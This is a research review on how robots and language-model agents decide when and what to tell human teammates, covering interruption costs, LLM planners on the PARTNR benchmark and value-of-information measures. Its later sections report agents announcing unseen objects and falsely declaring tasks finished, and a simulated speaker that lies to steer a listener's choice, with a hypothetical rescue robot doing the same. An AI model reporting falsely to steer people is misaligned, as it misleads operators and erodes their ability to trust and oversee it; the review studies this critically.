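Fifteen people did the task six times each, twice with each of three robots, in random order. One robot was silent. Another followed hand-written rules, such as asking where the person was going if every goal had a probability below 35%. The third used CommPlan.

| Robot | Mean reward | Mean completion time | Messages per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292 | 95.4 seconds | 0 |
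| Hand-written rules | −312 | 98.7 seconds | 4.4 |
| CommPlan | −236 | 88.4 seconds | 5.4 |

CommPlan earned significantly more reward than either of the others, although it sent the most messages. The reward covers time and collisions but not the penalty for sending messages. With 5.4 messages over 88 seconds, that penalty was probably about 5 points, so subtracting it would leave most of the 56-point lead over silence. Neither completion times (p = 0.11) nor participants' ratings of the robots differed significantly. Unhelkar and colleagues suggest that people may not have noticed a difference of a few seconds.

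The experiment is good evidence that well-chosen messages help a team, but weaker evidence about attention. Teams with the silent robot lost about 3 points a second, so the minimum penalty for a message was equivalent to about a third of a second of the team's time, and the maximum to about five seconds. Saying "Please make the next sandwich at location 2" takes longer than a third of a second. People can listen while they work, but nobody measured how much the sentence distracted them. In their comments, participants asked for more "communication back and forth", which suggests that nobody's attention was close to its limit.

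It is also unclear why the hand-written rules did so badly. The robot that used them planned its movements as though it could never speak and then added messages, much like the two-stage planner of Chitnis and colleagues. But in the kitchen, each message could change where the person went, and the robot's movements didn't account for that. Its rules for speaking were also cruder than CommPlan's, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The robot did slightly worse than the silent one, but that difference could be chance.

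A search robot faces a different problem from the kitchen robot, which never had a fact about the world that the person lacked. Both partners in the kitchen could see the whole state of the task, so the robot informed the person only of its own intentions, such as "I am going to location 3". To decide whether to report that room 3 is empty, CommPlan would have to include in its hidden state what the operator believes about the building. The kitchen model already has about 31 million states. Adding only which of four rooms the operator still considers possible would multiply that by 15, to about 465 million.

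Unhelkar and colleagues found it hard to set the penalty for communicating, and harder as the robot had more messages to choose from. A robot using CommPlan sometimes repeated itself, for example by telling a person twice where it was going. A longer interruption interval would discourage this, but it would also delay the next useful message.

### When people accept an interruption

*Modeling Information Exchange Opportunities for Effective Human-Computer Teamwork* (Kamar, Gal and Grosz, 2013) describes an experiment in which 26 people played a board game with a computer agent. Each player chased a moving target for ten rounds, and every target reached added 10 points to a shared score. The person could see both targets, but the agent lost sight of its own after the start. Once per game, the agent could interrupt the person to ask where its target was. The person could refuse, but if they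 agreed, both players lost a turn.

Kamar and colleagues calculated how much each request would raise or lower the shared score. They told some players that their partner was another person, though it was always the computer. The table shows how often people agreed to requests made in round 3, 5 or 7.

| Effect on shared score | Partner described as a computer | Partner described as a person |
|---|---|---|
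| −1.5 | 16%, 16%, 41% | 0%, 11%, 44% |
| +1 | 27%, 70%, 81% | 72%, 94%, 100% |
| +3.5 | 91%, 97%, 79% | 91%, 94%, 88% |
| +6 | 91%, 95%, 95% | 100%, 88%, 100% |

People usually agreed when the benefit was large, whether they thought a person or a computer was asking. When the benefit was small, they agreed much more often if they thought it was a person. They also agreed more often late in the game, even to requests that lowered the score. Kamar and colleagues attribute this to the person's own loss from agreeing, which shrank as the game went on. A request's effect on the person's half of the task predicted their answer better than its effect on the agent's half, although only the combined score counted.

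A robot that expected people to act in the team's interest would therefore misjudge some of them. The assumption that people agree whenever the total benefit is positive predicted 82% of the answers correctly. A model that also learned from past answers, both across people and for each person, predicted 88%.

Kamar and Grosz (2007), in *Applying MDP Approaches for Estimating Outcome of Interaction in Collaborative Human-Computer Settings*, point out that an interruption in this game always lowers the interrupted player's performance on their own half of the task, while the interrupter's may rise or fall. A robot's report may help the operator directly, so people who give extra weight to their own task should welcome it more. But the players could see the board and judge a request before answering. An operator has to read a report to judge its worth, and reading it uses most of the attention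 the report will take. After several dull reports, the operator may leave the next one unread.

### Volunteering facts or waiting for questions

A robot could avoid unwanted reports by waiting for the operator to ask. Researchers call this pulling information, and they call it pushing when the robot volunteers a report. Pulling lets the operator choose when to get a report, as the soldiers in the US Army experiment did with their robot. But people can ask only about things they think might have happened, so an operator who has no idea that the corridor has collapsed won't ask about it.

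Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, compared pushing and pulling information among teammates operating a simulated drone that takes photographs. A navigator tells the pilot about the next target, the pilot and the photographer agree on a height and speed, and the photographer reports whether the picture is good. The three communicate by text during 40-minute missions.

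In one experiment, 20 all-human teams sent about 105 messages per mission, or one every 23 seconds. As the teams gained experience, members volunteered more updates about their own status and asked fewer questions about the status of others. The average number of these questions fell from 12.5 to 8.3 per mission, though this drop could be due to chance. The total number of messages hardly changed, so practised teams seem to have replaced questions with updates. Teams that sent more messages tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.34). With only 20 teams, this is weak evidence, and teams in difficulty may have had more to discuss.

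A later experiment compared three kinds of pilot, each in ten teams: a novice, a trained experimenter who volunteered and requested information according to a script, and a "synthetic teammate", a computer model of human thinking. Teams scored an average of 249 with the novice, 293 with the synthetic pilot and 398 with the experimenter. The difference between the novice and the synthetic pilot could be due to chance, but teams with the synthetic pilot processed individual targets less efficiently than either kind of all-human team. The synthetic-pilot teams also scored lower on the last mission than on the first.

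Cooke and colleagues report that the teams with the synthetic pilot asked for information more than they volunteered it. This fits, but doesn't prove, the idea that an artificial teammate should volunteer more. The experimenter also flew the drone better than the other pilots and asked scripted questions as well as volunteering facts. The synthetic pilot's teammates had to follow a template for their messages because the pilot handled ordinary language poorly, and technical faults spoiled four of its missions.

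People may volunteer less information to a machine when things go wrong. In Bhatti, Demir and colleagues' *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, two participants operated a remotely piloted aircraft with a supposed AI teammate, played by a member of the research team. Under degraded conditions, trust and the amount of volunteered information rose between the two participants but fell between them and the AI. A search robot infers what its operator believes partly from what the operator tells it, so it may have the least information about those beliefs when something has gone wrong.

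*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reviews earlier research which found that people generally like teammates who volunteer information. But it also cites studies in which agents that disclosed more did not always improve people's decisions or gain more of their trust. How much an operator likes a talkative robot is therefore a poor guide to whether its reports are useful.

### A teammate that talks too much

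*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) compared all-human teams with teams that included an AI member. The AI spoke more often and for longer than its human teammates, but the mixed teams communicated less overall, which may have contributed to their lower performance.

In autumn 2025, Nia Nixon and colleagues tested what a talkative AI adds to a group and how it affects the other members. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes how 33 groups of three discussed by text chat whether to send a rescue team after a stranded climber. Seventeen groups had three students, and the other 16 had two students and a language model with the persona of a fellow student. Each discussion lasted about 18 minutes, and halfway through, the groups learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings.

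The AI contributed the most to the conversation in all 16 of its groups, but its messages contained less new information than the students' messages and less substance per turn. The students took up its contributions about as often as each other's. But they responded to one another less than students in all-human groups did (an average responsiveness score of 0.065, against 0.098), and felt that influence was less equally shared. Students also felt less valued in groups where the AI had a larger share of the conversation (a correlation of −0.52 across the 16 groups). These differences were there from the beginning and didn't grow during the discussion.

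Group size could explain part of this, as the researchers acknowledge, because a student in an AI group had only one other human to respond to, while a student in an all-human group had two. A comparison with pairs of students working without an AI would help separate the effect of adding an AI from that of removing a person. Results may also change with longer experience. *Out of sync* (2026) followed student teams with an AI teammate for five weeks and found that participants' views of their team's collaboration improved, even though they gave the AI low ratings for helpfulness.

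The AI in Nixon's experiment also had no private source of information about the mountain. A search robot has one, so its reports can be new in a way that the AI's comments were not. The results are a better argument against a robot's other possible messages, such as acknowledgements, summaries and repeated progress updates. If the operator and the medics share a channel with the robot, these messages could also leave the medics less room to tell the operator what they need.

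### Choosing the moment

An operator may want a fact, but not immediately. *FLUID* (2026), on systems that guide people through tasks, gives each message a window. The window opens when the user finishes speaking or first shows a need, and closes when the message is no longer useful. Messages outside the window score nothing, and the score for those inside depends on exactly when they arrive. For a report that the north corridor has collapsed, the window might open when the robot sees the rubble and close when the medics reach the corridor. If the operator is on a call that will end before then, the robot can wait until the call is over to report the collapse.

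Choosing when to report is harder when several people are listening. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) notes that a message in a group chat draws on the attention of everyone there. A ten-second report on a radio channel with six listeners takes a minute of human attention in total, even if only one of them needs it. The message cost should therefore account for the number of listeners, which gives the robot a reason to use a private channel for most facts.

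Text lets each person decide when to read, but it adds delay. When Cooke and colleagues compared text with voice in their drone simulation, people took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a text message, and teams with shorter delays performed better. That delay is harmless when a robot is reporting an empty room but could be serious when it is reporting a gas leak.

The robot could also ask before it speaks. In *Jarvis* (2026), a speech agent took part in group discussions of research papers. In one part it spoke as soon as it had something to say, and in the other it "raised a hand" and waited for permission. Participants gave it an average rating for not being intrusive of 3.57 when it spoke at once and 4.70 when it raised a hand. The hand-raising always came second, so participants may have got used to the agent. They rated the timing of its remarks about the same in both parts.

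Leaving the choice to the listener means that some messages may go unanswered. Dabbish and Kraut describe an earlier experiment with the same burning-building game, in which players did better when they could control their interruptions but failed to respond to a large fraction of them. For most facts, a robot might therefore signal that it has something to report and let the person decide when to hear it, interrupting only for a victim or an immediate danger.

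To draw that line, the robot has to compare the benefit of a message with the disruption it causes. *When Should the Agent Speak?* (An, 2026) surveys assistants that are always on, such as smart glasses, and organizes the research around this comparison. It finds two bodies of work that hardly cite each other. Between 1999 and 2017, researchers modelled the disruption carefully but had no assistants capable of doing much. Since 2024, developers have had capable assistants but have accounted for only parts of the disruption, using measures such as a penalty for false alarms or an estimate of mental load.

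An attributes the slow progress to the lack of an agreed measure of success. Health apps can vary the timing of their messages at random and see what users do next, as the Fitbit study did with step counts. Assistants for open-ended work have no comparable outcome to learn from. An proposes a benchmark with an explicit interruption cost, and used 131.5 hours of labelled material to check that its scores could distinguish between different policies for speaking. Until a measure reflects what interruptions do to people at work, designers will have to keep choosing the interruption cost by hand, as Unhelkar and colleagues did with their values of 1 and 15.

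## Leaving the decision to a language model

The planners in the earlier sections need a lot of preparation by hand. Chitnis and colleagues' robot needs a finite list of facts, and CommPlan needs prepared sentences and a message cost. If nobody thought of staircases when preparing the facts or sentences, neither robot can report that a staircase in the damaged building would hold a small robot but perhaps not two medics with a stretcher.

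A robot with a large language model as its planner needs much less preparation. The designer's program describes the situation in words, and the model writes the next action or message. It can phrase any fact, including one that nobody anticipated, and it has enough general knowledge to predict that medics will probably want the stairs. But the trade-off between speaking and acting isn't written down anywhere. A designer can't look up the penalty the model applies to sending a message, and it may not apply one at all.

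### From wording messages to choosing them

Early systems used a language model mainly for the wording. In *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication*, Chen, Fried and Topcu (2024) recruited 150 people for a maze game in which two players take turns moving the same piece. Each player sees different walls, and only one knows where the treasure is. A search program chose the agent's moves and the intent of each message, such as asking the person to move right. GPT-3.5 Turbo only sorted the person's messages into a few categories and answered the person's questions.

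In four out of five rounds, the agent reached the treasure in fewer turns when it could send messages. It sent an average of 17.6 messages a round, while its human partner sent 9.2. When two people played together, each sent about 7.3. The agent's message rate was set by a search program, not a language model. The program suggested a move to the person whenever it could find one.

### One planning step

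Newer planners let a language model choose when the robot speaks. Researchers often test them on *PARTNR* (2024), a benchmark of household tasks for a robot and a simulated human in three-dimensional homes. One task is to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to the kitchen shelves. Unlike the robot, the human can also clean, fill, pour and switch on things, so some tasks need both of them. In *PARTNR*'s own experiments, pairs of people outperformed people working alone.

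Whenever an agent finishes an action, the program builds a new prompt containing the task, the layout of the home as far as the agent knows it, the objects the agent has found, the available actions, and the agent's earlier reasoning and actions. The model writes a line or two of reasoning and then one action, such as "Navigate[table_0]", which other software carries out.

*Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) describes a version of PARTNR in which sending a message is one of the actions a model can choose. A model that sends a message can't move or pick anything up that turn. The program stores the message with its sender and the time, and adds it to the partner's next prompt. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür also built a version in which the model writes an action and an optional message together, so that speaking takes no time.

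In the damaged building, the model would choose between "search room 4" and "tell the operator that the north corridor has collapsed" the same way it chooses between two rooms to search. It would not have to calculate what the team would gain from the report.

These planners usually have no separate estimate of the partner's beliefs, so the stored messages are the main record of what the partner knows. Some planners keep very few messages, such as the one in Seo, Lim and colleagues' *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), which keeps the last three from either side and the agent's last ten actions. After three more messages, a robot using it would have no record of reporting that room 1 was empty and might report it again. Keeping more messages lengthens the prompt with old information. Researchers also disagree about how well models can work out a partner's false beliefs, even from a complete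 record.

### What shared facts are worth

The household experiment by Szlatincsán and colleagues, published in October 2026, shows how much a partner can gain from facts when nobody has to decide whether to send them. They varied three things independently:

- whether the robot and the simulated human exchanged what they knew about objects when they were in the same room;
- whether each could see what the other was doing there;
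- whether the model had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own.

This gives eight combinations. Szlatincsán and colleagues ran each one on 1,000 PARTNR tasks with four models, for 32 runs in total. The table shows the success rate and average number of simulation steps for the runs without prediction.

| Model | Neither | Exchanging facts | Seeing the partner | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
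| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9%, 4,214 | 54.3%, 4,914 | 58.8%, 4,022 | 62.3%, 3,781 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0%, 3,056 | 76.9%, 3,041 | 76.2%, 3,425 | 77.5%, 3,095 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 80.4%, 4,118 | 79.9%, 3,081 | 81.2%, 3,193 | 81.1%, 2,911 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.3%, 3,857 | 82.2%, 2,951 | 83.6%, 3,112 | 82.4%, 2,794 |

Exchanging facts reduced the number of steps most with Gemini, by 25%, and by 23% with DeepSeek, because the agents no longer had to search for things their partner had already found. Success hardly changed for the three stronger models. The robot usually finished its share of the work first and left the human working alone, and sharing information helped mainly by shortening that period.

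When agents could see their partners, the share of actions that moved things unnecessarily fell from 44% to 33% for Gemini, from 38% to 28% for DeepSeek, and by three or four percentage points for the Llama models. In this condition each agent also received whatever its partner could see at that moment, so some of the improvement may have come from this extra information.

The smallest model's success rate fell by 6.6 points, about three times the standard error of the difference, when it received facts without seeing its partner. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that the model couldn't infer why objects had moved, because the exchanged facts didn't indicate who had observed them. They didn't test this explanation, but their remedy of labelling each fact with its source is easy to apply. A robot could report "I cleared the north corridor" instead of "the north corridor is clear", and the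 operator would know that no medic had gone in.

Facts about objects also can't prevent all duplicated work, because two agents who know where the cup is can still both go to fetch it. When both agents knew where everything was from the start, the Llama models finished in 43% fewer steps, but most of the wasted effort remained.

Making the model predict its partner's next action lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by between 2.1 and 7.1 points. In the other comparison, the smallest model's success rate rose by 1.9 points, but this could easily be chance. The partner came up much more often in the models' reasoning, but the predictions were poor. Under partial observation, the best accuracy at predicting the type of the partner's next action was only about 35%. An agent that wrongly predicts that its partner will fetch a plate may not fetch the plate itself.

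This is a problem for using a language model to estimate the value of a report, because that value depends on what the operator would do without the report, and these models got that sort of prediction wrong. But the experiment used predictions only to choose actions, so it doesn't show how much wrong predictions would distort a choice of messages. The prediction prompts were also longer and described the partner's possible actions, which may have affected the results.

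The agents exchanged facts automatically and without penalty, so the study measures how much shared facts help, not whether a model can choose when to share them. The agents also had to be in the same room to share facts, whereas a rescue robot has to report to someone who can't enter the building. The "human" was a copy of the same language model and received the facts without having to stop work.

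### What models choose to send

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür tested this choice in May 2026 with two agents that started in different rooms and could send each other any text. The table shows the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. "Clashes" are the times when both agents were choosing an action and picked the same one on the same target.

| Setting | Success | Messages per task | Clashes |
|---|---|---|---|
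| No messages | 70.6% | 0 | 94.1% |
| A message takes a turn | 52.9% | 3.8 | 1.5% |
| A message takes a turn, with encouragement to talk | 47.1% | 4.2 | 0.0% |
| Messages are free | 41.2% | 13.4 | 22.4% |
| Messages are free, with encouragement to talk | 39.2% | 19.2 | 1.4% |

The messages nearly eliminated clashes in most settings, yet the agents completed fewer tasks. When sending a message used up a turn, success also fell by 37 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 5 for Mistral Large. Letting agents send messages without using a turn didn't help. Pynadath and Tambe's proof in favour of sharing everything applies to agents that share what they have observed, which these agents mostly did not do.

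Neither agent had seen about two-thirds of the objects the agents named. When sending a message used up a turn, only 59 of 511 mentions, or 12%, were of something that the sender had seen and the receiver hadn't. When it didn't, the figure was 8%, and the agents kept repeating nearly identical progress updates. In one task, the agents agreed that they had finished when they had completed none of it.

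The analysis doesn't separate false reports of unseen objects from other mentions of them, such as a plan to look for an apple that nobody has found. It also misses many objects that the agents described in ordinary words instead of by their exact simulator names. The sample size is unclear too. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür say the comparison covers 80 tasks, but most of the five success rates don't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 80, while all five fit a sample of 51. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may invent fewer objects.

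Still, the drop in success appeared in all three models. When Dongre and Hakkani-Tür left the unseen objects out of their analysis, the remaining messages brought the two agents' knowledge closer together. So the messages could have helped if the agents had reported only what they had seen.

### Turning assumptions into a choice

A planner can also make the model spell out what it is assuming before it decides whether to speak. Seo and colleagues, whose method dates from February 2026, noticed that a model's reasoning is full of unstated guesses, such as that a cupcake is in the living room or that a partner has already checked the cabinet. Their planner prompts the model in three stages. It first reasons about the available actions. It then picks out the important assumptions and arranges them in a tree of true-or-false branches, at most three levels deep, with an action at the end of each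 path. Finally, it scores every path:

$$U = L \cdot G - \lambda C.$$

Here $L$ is the estimated probability that the assumptions on the path are true, $G$ is how much the action would help if they were, and $C$ is the action's cost, which grows with distance for a movement and with length for a message. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily $C$ counts. The agent takes the action with the highest score. If the cupcake is probably not in the living room but the partner may have seen it, asking the partner may be the best action.

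A robot can use the same formula to decide when to volunteer a fact. In an invented example with $\lambda = 1$, there is a 60% chance that the medics plan to use the collapsed north corridor. Warning them has a benefit of 0.5 if they do and a penalty of 0.1 either way, so it scores 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.2. Searching room 4 has a one in three chance of finding the person, a benefit of 0.9 if it succeeds and a penalty of 0.2, so it scores 1/3 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the robot sends the warning instead.

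This approach compares benefits and drawbacks, as team planning does, but the language model supplies the numbers. To check them, Seo and colleagues had four experts score the same cases from 1 to 5. The model's scores differed from the experts' by about one point on average. That isn't very strong agreement, although Seo and colleagues consider it strong, because always scoring every case 3 would be off by only 1.2 points if the experts' scores were evenly spread.

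Scoring each path separately is also a weakness, because one action may be useful in several situations. Suppose a warning would help by 0.8 in two situations, each with a 30% probability, and digging would help by 0.8 in a third, with a 40% probability. At equal cost, the warning is the better choice because it has a 60% chance of being useful. But its two paths score only 0.24 each before costs, while the digging path scores 0.32, so the robot chooses to dig.

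Even so, the method did better than four earlier planners that relied on frequent messages. On ten household tasks with GPT-4o mini, it took an average of 42.8 steps and sent 1.7 messages, while the others took 47 to 64 steps and sent 6 to 10 messages. It also took the fewest steps with two smaller open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 4B. A version that could not send messages took 45.4 steps, still fewer than the earlier planners, so messages account for only 2.6 steps of the advantage.

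Twelve people then worked with the agent in the same simulated homes. They tried the full method, a version that never sent messages, and a version that had to send one before every physical action.

| Version | Average steps |
|---|---|
| Chooses when to send a message | 72.4 |
| Never sends one | 75.7 |
| Sends one before every physical action | 114.3 |

People gave the first version the highest average ratings on all four questions. They rated it significantly higher than the silent version for trust and for acting as they intended, and significantly higher than the talkative version for usefulness and efficiency. Some complained that the talkative version kept interrupting their work, and others said working with the silent version didn't feel like collaboration.

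The study is good evidence that constant messages slow people down, but an agent that talks before every action is a weak baseline. The comparison with a silent agent is more informative, and there the chosen messages saved only about three steps out of 76. They may matter more for trust than for speed, at least in homes where people can see much of what they need. The same number of messages might help the operator of a rescue robot more, because the operator can't see as much directly.

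### Learning when to talk from failures

A designer can also train the model to communicate better. In *LLawCo* (June 2026), Zhou, Gan and Cherian describe a way for a model to learn from its own failed tasks. The model explains why each attempt failed and condenses the explanations into at most five general rules, called laws. It then keeps the successful attempts that follow these laws and rewrites the reasoning behind each action to cite one of the laws. Further training on these examples teaches the model to follow the laws, which also appear in its prompt.

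Some laws are about messages. One model had a law to communicate "only when necessary", and another had one to put the task ahead of unnecessary communication, much as Chitnis and colleagues' ranking does. Other laws, such as not repeating an action that keeps failing, have little to do with a partner.

Zhou and colleagues added a "Talk" action to PARTNR and compared LLawCo with three earlier planners that could send messages and one that couldn't. The table shows the share of tasks each completed.

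| Model | Silent planner | Best earlier planner with messages | LLawCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 52% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73% | 70% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 64% | 70% | 74% |

LLawCo did better on every model than the three earlier planners that sent messages, and it sent only one or two messages per task. The earlier planners did better than the silent planner in only three of twelve comparisons. On the smallest model, LLawCo also did worse than the silent planner, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to that model's limited ability to use the Talk action.

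The gains over silence may not come from better messages, since LLawCo had extra training and the silent planner didn't. The comparison doesn't include a silent planner with the same training, so it can't separate the effect of the messages from that of the training. In Gemma's training examples, 78% of the citations were to two laws about getting close to objects and doing things in the right order, so much of what it learned probably had nothing to do with communication.

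The laws do give an operator a simple way to make a robot send more or fewer messages. In a separate test of 100 situations, the model chose to send a message 55% of the time without laws and 92% with them. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the law "Begin with a Plan" with "Prioritize Immediate Action", the figure fell to 19%. An operator could make such a change in seconds, without choosing a message cost. But the size of the effect is hard to predict from the wording, so the operator would have to test each new law before relying on it in a rescue.

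### A physical robot and real people

Most of these tests pair one language model with another. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, August 2026) instead paired a physical robot arm with each of five graduate students. Each pair built a structure out of coloured pieces. The student and the robot each had a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and they could talk about it aloud.

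GPT-5.4 nano planned the robot's moves, and smaller models transcribed and interpreted the person's speech. In one version, the model also estimated which of four pictures the person had. For each picture, it predicted what the person would do, compared the prediction with what they had done, and updated the probabilities. A rule-based program checked every move before the arm made it, and sent impossible ones back to the model with an explanation.

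| Robot | Average steps | Participants who finished | Trust afterwards (68.6 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with estimate of the person's goal | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
| Language model without it | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
| Program trained by trial and error in simulation | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

Estimating the person's goal seems to have helped, whereas predicting the partner's next action hurt performance in PARTNR. The tasks were very different, though. The robot here only had to choose among four possible goals, and it could ask about them. With only five participants, the difference of 1.2 steps could also be due to chance.

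The program that checked the robot's moves didn't check its messages. A similar message check would be easy to add for the kind of error that Dongre and Hakkani-Tür found, because a robot usually keeps a list of what it has seen. Software could compare each report with that list and stop the robot from announcing a victim in a room it has never entered. It would not stop true reports that don't help the operator.

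A language model also has to decide how much detail to put in a message. For *Robots Ask the Way* (2026), 20 people wrote directions for a simulated robot and often left out exact distances and times. The robot succeeded in 23% of its runs with directions in this looser style, and in 20% with more detailed directions from a language model. These messages went from people to a robot, so the results don't show how much detail an operator would want, but they suggest that more precise messages aren't always more useful.

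Mangalindan and colleagues also ran their building task in simulation. Two copies of the program trained by trial and error finished every structure, in five steps on average, while two language-model planners finished only 60% within the limit of 15. With people, however, the language-model robot was a much better partner than the trained program. The program had learned to work with a copy of itself, and four of the five students found its behaviour so frustrating that they gave up. A ranking of planners based on simulated partners, as in the PARTNR studies, may therefore change when one partner is a person.

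## Whether a fact is worth the belief it changes or the decision it improves

A robot can value a report by how much it reduces the operator's uncertainty, as Chitnis and colleagues do with weighted entropy, or by how much it improves the team's performance, as Pynadath and Tambe do. The two measures often agree, because people usually want to know about the things they are deciding. When they disagree, a robot that has time to send only one message may choose the wrong one.

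### A blocked corridor and a spare battery

Suppose medics plan to reach a casualty by the north corridor, which takes 5 minutes if it is clear and 25 if they have to dig through rubble. The south corridor always takes 10. The operator thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the north corridor is blocked, so the expected time going north is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 25 = 7 minutes, and going north is sensible. The robot then finds that the north corridor is blocked. If it reports this, the medics go south and save 15 minutes.

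The robot has also found a spare battery in one of eight rooms. The operator considers all eight equally likely, and nobody needs a battery.

The corridor report lowers the operator's entropy by 0.1 ln 10 + 0.9 ln(1/0.9), or about 0.33 nats. The battery report lowers it by ln 8, or about 2.08 nats. A robot that chooses the report that most reduces unweighted uncertainty would therefore report the battery instead of the corridor, and the medics would walk into the rubble.

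| What the robot could report | Fall in entropy (nats) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| The north corridor is blocked | 0.33 | 15 minutes |
| The north corridor is clear (if it were) | 0.33 | 0 |
| Which room holds the battery | 2.08 | 0 |

Weights can correct the choice. If the operator gives both possibilities for the corridor a weight above about 6.4 (2.08 divided by 0.33, before rounding) and leaves the battery's weight at 1, the robot reports the corridor. But with the same weight, the robot would also report "the corridor is clear" ahead of the battery, although that report would only confirm the existing plan.

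A fixed weight also goes out of date, as STEAM's fixed penalty for a mistake did. Suppose the medics have passed the junction where the two routes split, and going back would now take as long as digging. The news no longer saves any time, but the operator still gives the blockage a probability of 0.1, so the report's score doesn't change. The operator could lower the weight when the medics pass the junction. To do this automatically, the robot would need to know which routes the medics can still take and how long each one is. It could then calculate the time saved directly.

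The Bregman divergence, the repaired version of the entropy score, does better here. With every weight equal to 1, it gives 2.30 for the blocked corridor, 0.11 for a clear one and 2.08 for the battery, so the robot makes the right choice. This is partly luck, because with ten rooms the corridor and the battery would tie, and with eleven the battery would score higher.

People's sense of relevance doesn't follow entropy closely either. In *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* (Warstadt, Agha and Franke, 2026), participants estimated the probability that the answer to a question was "yes" before and after reading a reply, and rated how relevant the reply was. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the reply would be if the truth were "yes" than if it were "no", predicted the ratings better than the change in entropy or Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far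 one belief is from another.

The difference matters when good evidence leaves the operator less certain. The sound of falling masonry is nine times as likely if the north corridor is blocked as if it is clear. If the robot reports the sound, the operator's probability that the corridor is blocked rises from 0.1 to 0.5, enough to send the medics south. A Bayes factor of 9 is substantial evidence, yet the entropy of the operator's belief rises from 0.33 to 0.69 nats.

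Participants also rated some answers substantially relevant while reporting that their own probability estimates hadn't changed. Warstadt and colleagues suggest that an answer may make people surer of an estimate without changing it, or that people sometimes judge relevance on behalf of another listener. They conclude that belief change alone can't explain relevance.

### Decisions the robot cannot foresee

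The example favours the decision-based measure because it lists every decision that matters. A real operator also faces decisions that aren't on the list. An hour later, a radio may run low and someone may need the battery after all, or a second team may arrive at the north door. An inquiry may later ask which rooms the robot had searched when the operator called off the rescue.

In principle, the robot could include all of these. The value of a fact $i$ would be

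$$V(i) = \sum_d P(d)\,\big[U_d(\text{told } i) - U_d(\text{not told } i)\big],$$

where $d$ is a decision the operator may face, $P(d)$ is the probability of facing it, and $U_d$ is how well it turns out. If finding the battery without help would take 40 minutes, and a message takes one minute of the team's time, the report is worth sending once the chance of needing the battery exceeds 2.5%. But nobody can say whether that chance is 1% or 5%, and the robot would need a similar guess for everything it has seen. A weight is a cruder way of recording that the operator wants to know something, but the operator doesn't have to give a reason.

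Oversight is even harder to include in a report's calculated value. Suppose a medic has heard a voice from room 3 and the robot reports that the room is empty. The operator can then see that the robot's camera may be failing, which could be more useful to know than anything else the robot reports. But a robot that assumes its camera works would give the report little value, because it has classed the room as empty and the medics don't plan to go there. In general, a robot that values reports using its own model of the world will undervalue those that would expose errors in that model. So an operator should probably ask for some routine reports regardless of their calculated value.

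Warstadt and colleagues note that people in conversation can judge how informative an answer is without a list of possible actions or a value for each outcome. A decision-based measure requires both, so they left such measures out of their comparison. Their results therefore don't show whether a decision-based measure would have predicted the ratings better.

### Useful falsehoods

Another problem with judging a report only by the next decision is that a false report may improve that decision more than a true one. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simulated game. A listener picks one of three objects, each worth the sum of the values of its colour and shape. For example, green is worth 2, blue −2 and a circle 1. Only the speaker knows the values, and may send one message, true or false, giving a value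 for one feature.

One simulated speaker's only goal is to give the listener accurate beliefs, so it picks a true message at random. Another chooses messages according to the reward the listener can expect from its next choice. The simulation covered all 84 possible sets of three objects from a group of nine.

| Speaker | True messages | Reward from the set the speaker planned for | Average reward across all sets |
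|---|---|---|---|
| Informs the listener | 100% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Improves a choice among three objects | 36% | 1.28 | 0.52 |
| Improves a choice among all nine objects | 53% | not applicable | 0.95 |

Planning for a single choice more than doubled the reward from that choice, but nearly two-thirds of the messages were false, and the listener did slightly worse than the informed listener when choosing from other sets. The speaker might exaggerate the value of circles to steer the listener towards a particular circle, and the listener would then overrate every other circle. When the speaker planned for all nine objects, its messages became more truthful and far more useful in general. The speakers in the table choose their messages with some randomness. A speaker that instead always sent its best message for all nine objects was truthful every time and earned an average of 1.28 across all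 sets, well over twice what the purely informative speaker earned.

This supports the case for considering later decisions. A rescue robot with room for one short message might report that the north corridor is blocked, when it is only slow, to send the medics south. The next team would then avoid a usable corridor. The simulated listeners believed every report, but an operator who caught one false report would probably start to doubt the rest.

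A designer can prevent false reports by letting the robot send only what it believes, as Chitnis and colleagues do. This is harder with a language model, which can write anything. According to *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts* (2024), developers usually train models for honesty and helpfulness as separate goals, which assumes a model can achieve both at once.

People seem to care about both when they speak. Sumers, Ho and colleagues, in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, treat truthfulness as the effect of a message on the listener's beliefs and relevance as its effect on the listener's actions. Their speaker maximizes

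$$U = \lambda\,U_{\text{relevance}} + (1-\lambda)\,U_{\text{truth}} - C,$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and $C$ is the cost of the message. They tested this with human speakers, in a game where a true message could be useless and a false one helpful. In the first experiment, participants' messages fitted a combination of the two goals better than either goal alone. In the second, where the goals conflicted, participants traded one off against the other by degrees and did not put either strictly first.

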